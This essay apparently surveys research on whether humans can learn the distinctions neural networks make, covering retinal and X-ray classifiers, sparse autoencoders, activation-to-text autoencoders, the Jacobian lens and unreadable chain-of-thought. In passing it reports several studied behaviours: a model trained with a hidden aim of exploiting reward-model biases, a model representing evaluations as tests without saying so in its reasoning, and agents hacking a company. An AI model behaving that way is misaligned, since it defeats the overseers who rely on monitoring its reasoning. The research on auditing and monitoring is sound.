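In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer overall, with more branches and more branching points. They also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The first three differences probably overlap a good deal, since a longer network of vessels tends to have more branches.

The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists did no better than guessing, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After a brief lesson, their scores improved by 2.63 standard deviations, which is a very large gain. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that the non-experts improved too. The study had no comparison group that studied other material, so some of the gain could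 come from practice. But practice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain in people who started at chance.

Such a gain can still leave people far behind the best networks. The laboratory's own network had an AUC of only 0.73, so the researchers were looking for signs in a weak version of the signal. A later paper from the same group, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, lists results from several studies:

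| Network | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues, 2018 | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues, 2021 | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | 3,306 | 0.73 |

The networks were tested on different photographs, so the table doesn't measure the effect of training data exactly. But it suggests that much of the signal is hard to learn from a few thousand examples.

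Simple measurements can recover part of what the network detects. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work by the same group on young adults, which combined features such as the colour around the optic disc, the disc's shape (more oval in female eyes) and the path of the arteries. Together the measurements gave an AUC of 0.779, or about 59% of the best network's advantage over guessing. Delavari and colleagues (2023) object that this work tested about 40 measurements on a single dataset without allowing for chance findings. It also used a formula to combine exact measurements, which a doctor looking at a photograph would find hard to imitate.

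At first, viewers seem to have struggled partly because they didn't know what to look for, and a brief lesson on the five differences partly fixed that. The display may explain some of the remaining difficulty. If the area around the disc is only slightly darker in men, a viewer can't easily tell that from an underexposed photograph. Brightness printed as a number would be easy to compare. Flat photographs also leave out depth. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs, 0.84 from single cross-sections and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. But the best networks needed only photographs, so missing depth can't be the whole explanation.

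Viewing all of a network's training photographs would take a person less time than their number suggests. Someone who spent five seconds on each of 1.78 million photographs would need about 2,500 hours, not much more than Victor Zue spent learning to read spectrograms. They would also need to be told the right answer each time, and a network usually goes through its training material more than once. Even so, a failure to match the network after a brief lesson is weak evidence of what a person could learn with that much practice.

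In the 2025 study of eyes damaged by diabetes, two networks distinguished male from female patients with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The highlights fell mostly on the centre of the retina in women, and on the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suspect that the disease affects the sexes differently, but they stress that highlights show which regions influence a network's output, not which feature it uses. Doctors have nothing specific to learn from this result until such a feature is identified and verified.

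### Race in X-rays

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a harder case in 2022. Networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, with AUCs above 0.9 for chest X-rays. Radiologists knew of no way to do this, and since race is a social category, there was no obvious reason to expect a visible sign.

The researchers tested the likely explanations one at a time. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and patients' recorded diseases gave 0.61. The networks also kept much of their accuracy when the researchers hid differences in bone density. Unlike the tumour-adipose feature, none of these explanations came close to accounting for the result.

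Any image combines coarse shapes, such as the outline of the lungs, with fine texture. When the researchers removed the coarse shapes, the X-rays looked almost uniformly grey to people, but the networks could still predict race from them. The display clearly limits what people can see in these filtered images, and increasing the contrast might help. That limit wouldn't explain why radiologists see no sign of race in ordinary X-rays, where the signal might be faint, spread over the whole image, or visible but unfamiliar. Classifiers are also sensitive to patterns that people barely notice in images altered to fool the classifiers.

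The X-rays may also carry information about how the hospital made them. In 2024 William Lotter found that networks' predictions of race depended partly on technical settings, such as the contrast range and how much of the body the image covered. If hospitals tend to X-ray different groups of patients under different conditions, a network can use those conditions to predict race. A radiologist who learned to do the same could predict race better on those images without learning anything new about her patients' bodies, and the skill might not work at another hospital.

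## Can a language model's internal states be put into words?

A language model's internal states are long lists of numbers, which nobody can read by eye the way a radiologist can look at an X-ray that a network has classified. Researchers have tried to translate these states into words. Some methods label single features, some generate a paragraph about a whole activation vector, and some list the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce. A translation should be both accurate about the model and clear enough to be useful to a reader, but it can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

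### A dictionary of directions

Superposition packs features into overlapping directions that nobody knows in advance. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that tries to recover them. It has a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called a dictionary. For each activation vector x, it computes a strength f for every direction, with none below zero, and rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

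Training adjusts the directions and the calculation of the strengths to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...).

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is a penalty for using the dictionary, and λ sets how large the penalty is.

The triangle of fur, feathers and scales shows why the penalty on total strength helps. A photograph with only fur becomes (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), can rebuild this pair with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary containing the fur direction needs only a strength of 1. Both rebuild the pair exactly, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training on many such photographs favours the original directions.

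The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too low. If λ is 0.1, the total of penalty and error is smallest when fur has a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Some newer versions avoid this by limiting how many directions can be active at once.

Each direction in the finished dictionary is a learned feature, represented by a list of numbers with no label. To label it, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest and looks for what they have in common. In the 2024 study with 34 million features, Anthropic's researchers found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in photographs.

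The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Skipping those entries would cut the time needed to check the labels from 65 years to about 23.

The missing variance can matter a lot. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

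A larger dictionary leaves less unexplained, but it also changes the features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Someone who learns one dictionary's labels may therefore have learned a level of detail that the researchers chose rather than the one the model uses.

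### Labels that fit the examples

Suppose the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly are all about dogs, so the labeller writes "dogs". The feature may also respond more weakly to wolves, foxes and the bark of a tree. The label would then fit every passage the labeller saw but miss many others that activate the feature.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. To test each label, they had GPT-4 predict from the label alone how active the neuron would be at each word of other passages. They scored the label by how well the predictions matched the real activations, with 1 as a perfect score. Just over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, reached 0.8. Labels written by people scored poorly too.

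Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they are harder to label than the features in a dictionary. But even a label that scores well on this test may describe something the model doesn't use. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels that had looked especially reliable in the same study. They checked whether each neuron responded to everything its label covered and nothing else, and whether altering the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. The labels had high error rates, and altering the neurons had little or no effect of the kind the labels implied.

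A label can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The labels for these models scored about as highly on automatic tests as those for trained models.

Even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so one of its features might respond reliably to "river". The label "river" would be correct, but it would describe a pattern in the text rather than anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a comparison, which, like a control group, shows how much of the score would appear without training. They also recommend measuring how abstract the features are.

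### From numbers to a paragraph and back

A label of a few words can't describe a whole activation vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. Their **natural language autoencoder** consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
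2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a new vector ĥ.
3. Training changes both copies to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

Suppose that half of the activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions could always output the mean and score 0. If the descriptions reduce the average squared error to 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The real autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

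The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether people can understand the description. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on readable summaries from another model, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

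A readable description could still hide a code, for instance in the order of its points. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased the text and translated it into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to have relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In these cases, the descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model produced a word of it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

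The descriptions are also often wrong about details. For a passage on Korean history, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check claims about the passage against its text, but they have no such record for claims about what the model is planning. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may add a plausible guess that the activation doesn't support.

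Researchers can test such a claim by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that the model would end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. So the descriptions captured something that affected the output, although some of the altered lines were barely coherent.

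### Rebuilding an activation or teaching a reader

The reconstruction score measures how much this particular reconstructor can recover from a description, though Pierucci and colleagues take it as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. The reconstructor has an advantage over a human reader because it starts as a copy of the model under study and has trained on a vast number of descriptions.

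A similar system might describe one of the birdsong recordings as "typical of the eastern group". A reconstructor that already encodes the features of that group could rebuild the activation quite well from this description, but the birdwatcher would learn nothing about how eastern birds sound. "The second note falls faster" would help her far more, yet it might score badly because the activation also encodes the microphone's hiss, the time of day and much else that the sentence leaves out. The score is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a description teaches a person anything.

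The length of the descriptions is another obstacle. A description of the activation at a single position in the text can be about 500 tokens long, or some 375 words. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about three minutes to read it. Reading a description for every position in a 1,000-token answer would take more than 50 hours.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly used language models to read the descriptions. In five tests, a model tried to infer from the descriptions something the researchers already knew, and scores rose as training went on. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers say a model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that people need one.

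A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the systems used to score its answers. It had learned of these biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, from documents about an invented research paper, and further training had taught it to exploit them. Another language model, acting as an auditor, had to find the cause of the first model's odd behaviour. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could succeed even without access to the training data, because the autoencoder's descriptions linked the model's use of chocolate to biases in scoring. Sparse autoencoder features revealed separate quirks, including one for chocolate, but not their shared cause.

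This is good evidence that the descriptions can help a capable reader form an explanation. But the auditor reading them was a machine, and they didn't help it find significantly more of the quirks themselves. The researchers checked samples of the automatic grading by hand, but they report no experiment in which people used the descriptions to predict what a model would do.

### Words the model is ready to produce

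*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) translates activations into single words instead of paragraphs. Its **Jacobian lens** estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

The method measures how a small change to each number in a middle layer affects each number in the final layer. For layer ℓ, the researchers average these effects over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts:

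J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Averaging matters because a state might lead to a particular word in one context for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. The lens reads an activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.

Suppose the middle-layer activation is (3, 1), and that in the final layer the first number favours "ant" and the second favours "spider". Suppose also that raising the first number by 1 in the middle layer usually raises the second number by 2 in the final layer, and that raising the second by 1 in the middle layer usually raises the first by 1 in the final layer. The lens then converts (3, 1) into (1, 6) and ranks "spider" first, whereas reading the middle-layer numbers as if they were final-layer numbers would suggest "ant".

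Gurnee and colleagues found real cases like this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed the word "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component of the activations with an ant component changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

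They define the **J-space** as the set of states formed by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, none with a negative strength. The J-space typically accounts for a small part of the variance in the activations, never more than 10%.

That small part has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, rescaled to the same strength, this happened in only 5% of trials.

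Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of how much of the meaning a translation captures. A description that accounts for 70% of the variance could in principle miss the entire J-space, while a list of words from the J-space could account for less than 10% and still include most of what the model can report.

### What the model uses without a word for it

Much of what a language model does does not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then answered "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during both tasks, so someone reading the list of words could not have told that it affected only one of them.

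In another test, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width and broke each line in roughly the right place. This requires some record of the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same change had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

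People who learned to sort the striped discs could similarly use a distinction that they struggled to state. Someone trying to understand how the model breaks lines may learn more by studying many examples than by asking for a verbal account.

The lens may also miss things because each direction corresponds to only one token. For example, "prompt injection", an instruction hidden in a text to hijack a model, shows up as two separate words. A list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The researchers can't make sense of some lists and don't know whether these contain noise, concepts with no one-word name or something they have failed to recognise. The lens can express a concept only in words that the model already has, which is a serious drawback for anyone looking for concepts that people lack.

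### Coining a word

If no existing word fits, researchers can coin one. Hewitt and colleagues proposed such words to avoid repeating long explanations, and add that a short name can become part of other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". A new name may also keep readers from assuming they already know what it refers to. When researchers find a neuron that tracks roughly what people call sentiment, naming it "sentiment" suggests a closer match than they have shown.

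In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained such words. A language model represents every word it reads as a list of numbers. The researchers added one new list to Gemma, a small Google model, and started it at the values for a neutral word such as "accurate". They then trained the model on 2,100 examples, each pairing a question with an answer of the desired kind. Each question ended with a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. The training changed only the new word's numbers.

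They could then ask the model to define the word. To test a definition, they replaced the new word with it and measured how far this moved the model's answers from its usual style towards that of the training examples. The table gives this shift as a percentage, which exceeds 100 when the effect is stronger than in the examples.

| Style of answer | New word | Model's definition | Best one-word synonym |
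|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to help | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Deliberately wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven styles | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions generally worked well, but not for the word "like". In that case, the new word controlled the model's style almost perfectly, but the model's definition of it left out most of what mattered.

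In an early trial with a word for one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as one of the word's synonyms. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request for brevity but people don't.

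Using the word "lack" changes the model's behaviour in the right way, so it passes the causal test that many feature labels fail. But the word is useless for teaching a person. She would have to see several short answers before she could guess what it meant, and by then she would have learned more from the answers than from the word.

These experiments tested how models respond to the words, not whether people can learn them. The words for the seven styles would be easy to learn, since everyone knows what a short or flattering answer is. Another word, for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability, would be a more promising test because nobody has a ready-made concept for it. Researchers could show people pairs of answers, tell them which one fits the word, and then test them on new pairs. A control group could study the same pairs with the word but without being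 told which answer fits. If the first group did better, researchers would then need to check that it hadn't just learned to choose the longer or more formal answer.

### When people try to predict the model

Experimenters have run tests of this kind with older aids. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues studied whether people could predict the activity of units inside an image classifier. Participants saw pictures that made a unit very active and pictures that made it inactive, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time when the example pictures were artificial ones that a program had designed to activate the unit, and 92% of the time when the examples were ordinary photographs, although the researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline.

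The example pictures stayed on the screen, so the test measured aided access. It still shows that people can work out what a unit responds to from a few good examples, without a label. It also shows why an aid should be compared with a simple alternative, since the artificial pictures would have looked very successful if tested alone.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict the answers of text classifiers and of models that use tables of data. In one kind of test, people predicted a model's answers to new cases, studied explanations of other cases, and then predicted again without seeing any explanations. In the other, they saw an explanation of one case and predicted how the model would respond to an altered version. Of five types of explanation, only two clearly helped, each in only some conditions. People's ratings of the explanations didn't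 predict which ones would help them.

That last result is a reason for caution about how researchers usually evaluate features. In a 2023 study at Anthropic, for example, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of single neurons and sparse autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and scored the features much higher. This is fair evidence that the features are easier to describe, but it doesn't show that a reader could use the descriptions to predict what the model will do.

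The evaluations described above for natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and new words relied on language models, changes to the model's behaviour or the researchers' own judgement. They do not show whether an outsider with one of these aids could predict a model's behaviour better than someone who spent the same time reading its ordinary answers.

### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English

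Many language models already write about their own work in a chain of thought before answering. This text works partly as a notepad. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model's performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. Levine notes that current safety practice depends on people monitoring this text. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning in readable language.

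The text isn't always so readable. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers, whatever the reasoning looks like. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed several languages. The company later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced the model's performance.

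Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI documented unusual wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model used ordinary words such as "watchers", "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" in terse phrases where their usual meanings didn't fit. Arun Jose then examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, apart from Claude models, sometimes wrote nearly unreadable passages before giving a clear answer. The problem got worse on harder questions.

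It is uncertain how much such passages mean. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped the model answer. But when he generated many attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were just as likely to be right as the others. The odd text may be partly a useful shorthand and partly a leftover from training.

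The natural language autoencoders provided further evidence in 2026 that training can pull text away from ordinary English. The verbalizer started from readable summaries, but its writing got steadily worse as training continued. Its training did not reward clear prose, just as R1-Zero's had not rewarded clear reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. In ten of 16 sets of test transcripts, descriptions of the model's activations contained such signs in more than 5% of cases. In seven of those ten, the model's written text never mentioned the possibility. The researchers can't verify these descriptions directly, but altering the relevant activations made the signs more or less common as expected, and making the tests more realistic tended to make them rarer. Levine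 adds that newer models can increasingly reason without any written chain of thought.

People have trouble telling how the steps in a model's reasoning are connected, even when they can read every sentence. In 2025, Mosh Levy and colleagues asked participants which earlier step had influenced a later one. The researchers had worked out the correct answers by changing the text and seeing what happened. Participants were right 29.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

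Another study from 2025 suggests that text can be useful to a machine without being clear to people. Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues trained small language models on several kinds of reasoning text. The models performed best after training on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, even though 100 participants rated that reasoning the hardest to interpret. Hase and Bansal found that ratings aren't a test of understanding, but the result fits the finding that garbled descriptions could still be used to rebuild an activation.

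Whether readers could learn a model's private usage depends on how consistent it is. If "watchers" nearly always refers to the people who check the model's work, a short glossary might be enough, much as one instruction sheet was enough for beginners to sort photographs of chicks. If the word means something different each time, or nothing at all, no glossary will help. To test this, researchers could write a glossary from half of a model's transcripts, give it to one of two groups of readers, and ask both groups to predict what the model does next in the other half.

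## Are some machine distinctions beyond every human learner?

A glossary of a model's private words would help only if readers could learn what the words refer to. In most of the cases so far, people may have failed to learn a distinction because the lesson was short or the display was poor, even for sex in retinal photographs and race in X-rays. Some researchers suspect that models also use distinctions for which people have no concept. Pierucci and colleagues call these **xeno-representations** and begin with a mathematical argument that many could exist.

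### More properties than descriptions

The argument counts the ways of sorting a network's internal states. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each either on or off, so it has 2³ = 8 possible states. The argument treats any set of states as a property. For example, "the first neuron is on" is a property that covers four of the eight states. Each state can be in a set or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties.

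If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many possible states. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so all of them could in principle be listed, starting with the shortest. But no such list could include every property a state can have. Given any list of properties P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and any sequence of different states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, we can define a new property that each state sₙ has exactly when it lacks Pₙ. This property differs from every Pₙ, so the list is incomplete. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

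The proof is correct, but it applies equally to a thermometer. The liquid can stand at infinitely many heights, so most sets of heights have no finite description. A thermometer has no concepts, so the proof alone doesn't show that machines use concepts people lack.

Real networks also store each number with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. In principle, anyone could describe a property by listing the states it covers. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that the gap then becomes a matter of how long the description is. A layer of 20 on/off neurons has as many states as the panel of 20 switches, and descriptions of nearly all its properties are as hard to shorten as the random table.

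However, the network uses almost none of these properties. Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity in the input and affects what the model computes. A network can use only the distinctions that its weights allow it to compute, and the weights are a finite description. For a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, that description is 2 gigabytes long. It is useless as an explanation, but because it exists, the counting argument can't show that a trained network uses even one indescribable distinction. Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiment.

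Even if researchers found a xeno-representation, people might still be able to learn it. Ancient Greek mathematicians did not treat zero as a number, but children now learn to at primary school.

### Three signs of a candidate

Researchers keep finding familiar distinctions in models, even though models might hold many unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They suspect that the search methods are the reason. A probe needs examples that people have already labelled, and researchers often judge a feature by how easily they can name it. The lack of unfamiliar distinctions in the results so far is therefore weak evidence that models have none.

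They imagine a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. People might call all of these "overturned expectations", but the model could be tracking something more specific. The example is hypothetical. To find a real one, they suggest looking for three signs:

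1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of inputs.
2. Changing the structure has reliable effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe the structure give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

They also recommend comparing the effects with those of random changes of the same size and confirming them on fresh data. These checks matter because the search is so wide. If researchers tested 10,000 useless directions and accepted any result with a p-value below 0.01, about 100 would appear to work.

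The first two signs would show that there is something to learn. The third is harder to interpret, because an ordinary mixture could produce it too. A direction halfway between "dogs" and "tax law" might be stable and affect the model's answers, yet no single label would fit it. So researchers would first have to check whether a candidate is just a mixture of familiar features.

They could then try to teach people the feature. People would sort passages by whether the feature is active, find out after each guess if they were right, and take a test on new passages. If they passed, the feature would be learnable even though nobody could name it. Only repeated failure, with varied lessons and plenty of practice, would suggest that it was beyond them.

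### Are the valuable parts the ones that rules can't capture?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to settle part of the question by logic. The argument concerns large language models (LLMs) and expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that followed "if ... then" rules collected from human specialists. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
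2. A set of human-readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

The fourth step relies on the history of expert systems, which contained only as many rules as their builders could collect and maintain. That history provides little evidence about a much larger set of rules that someone might extract from a trained model. The language model on paper is already a set of readable rules, but it is far too long to serve as an explanation.

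Cheng replies that the obstacle is structural, because discrete rules can't express variables that depend on one another continuously. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox with perfect skill. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. But a short formula can often express this kind of dependence. For the striped discs, "width plus tilt is more than 10" makes the required width vary continuously with the tilt.

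The conclusion is also stronger than the argument supports. If rules reproduced 95% of a model's medical diagnoses, they would be incomplete, but the model's value wouldn't lie entirely in the other 5%. Cheng cites a weaker result, a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. Such an explanation can still be useful if those inputs are rare or unimportant.

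Even if Cheng is right about rules, the argument may limit only what people can explain, because they can learn skills that they can't put into words. Cheng makes this point in discussing *wu*, a Chinese term for insight gained through practice. An apprentice watches, tries and accepts correction until he can do what the master does, and Cheng compares this process to the training of a language model.

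One weakness of the comparison is that models train on far more examples than an apprentice butcher needs. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 80,000 years to read that much text. If a distinction took that much experience to learn, and nobody could find a better set of examples, no human could take in enough to learn it.

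### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the opposite conjecture, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand "everything important for the behaviour" of any intelligence "with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak version covers only "most important behaviour".

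An explanatory complexity class would group minds by what they can explain, much as computer scientists group problems by how hard they are to compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition to later work. They allow people unlimited time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools, so the conjecture could be true even if nobody could draw a model's distinctions unaided.

They say they offer no arguments for its truth, only an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind that can explain things at all can understand any other mind of the same class. But as the language model on paper showed, a person could simulate a system without understanding it.

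They also argue that interpretability research depends on some version of the conjecture being true. If most of a model's important concepts were incomprehensible, researchers could not explain the model. This gives researchers a reason to find out whether the conjecture is true, but not a reason to believe it.

The weak version is also hard to test until somebody defines "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained as a possible measure, but a high share can still leave out much of what matters, as with the J-space.

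Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that optimism might often be justified, because the regularities that help a network solve a task may also help people understand it. Someone who compresses the network's workings to their essentials might therefore arrive at familiar concepts.

They also show how this could go wrong. In their account, the length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to describe the network's components and how they connect, plus the number needed to relate those components to human concepts. Suppose the first part takes 500 bits and the second takes 100, for a total of 600. A compressed version might cut the first part to 300. If the second rises to 250, the total is 550 and the explanation has improved. If the second rises to 350, the total is 650 and the explanation has got worse, as happened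 when Nicod compressed the axioms of logic.

Their formal results don't assume that explanatory optimism is true. The second cost depends on the reader, and they note that researchers have studied it less than the first. Experiments with human learners could measure it.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The **natural abstraction hypothesis**, proposed in 2021 by the independent AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect people and neural networks to share some concepts. The hypothesis is that the world itself makes some summaries useful to almost anyone, so very different learners will tend to discover the same ones. For example, a balloon contains an enormous number of air molecules, but someone who wants to know whether it will burst can ignore nearly all the details and use the pressure.

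AlphaZero fits this idea well, since researchers found many human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. There is also some evidence that networks come to resemble one another. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Platonic representation hypothesis, Minyoung Huh and colleagues' proposal that increasingly capable models converge on a shared picture of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić later adjusted the measurements for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although the models still tended to agree about close neighbours. For example, two models might both place wolves next to dogs and foxes but arrange the whole animal kingdom differently.

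Pierucci and colleagues point out that agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Two networks could both learn a distinction that no person makes. People and networks also have different uses for the same material. Faint texture may help a network that has to label thousands of photographs, but a person trying to catch a moving dog can ignore it.

### Image patterns that predict the answer

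**Adversarial images** may be the clearest example of a distinction that networks share but people don't make. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often very slightly, to change a network's answer. For example, the network may label an altered photograph of an elephant as a clock, though a person still sees an elephant. The same alteration often causes errors in networks with different designs.

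A signal can be strong overall but too faint to notice at any one point, because small changes add up. A classifier much simpler than a real network might multiply the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 255, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add the results. An attacker could then raise each pixel with a positive weight by 2 and lower each one with a negative weight by 2. Each change shifts the total by only 0.02, but a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them, so the total shifts by about 1,311. To get the same effect by switching pixels between black and white, the attacker would have to change 514 of them.

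Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns altered to produce these errors carry real information about the objects in photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as malfunctions. The paper calls such patterns **non-robust features** because they predict the right answer but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

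To test this, the researchers altered photographs so that a network gave the wrong answer, then relabelled them with that answer. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked wrong. The researchers trained a new network on only these pictures, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well. It could not have learned what cats look like from the visible dog, so it must have learned from the faint pattern. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes what happened when the researchers removed non-robust features from the training pictures. New networks became harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

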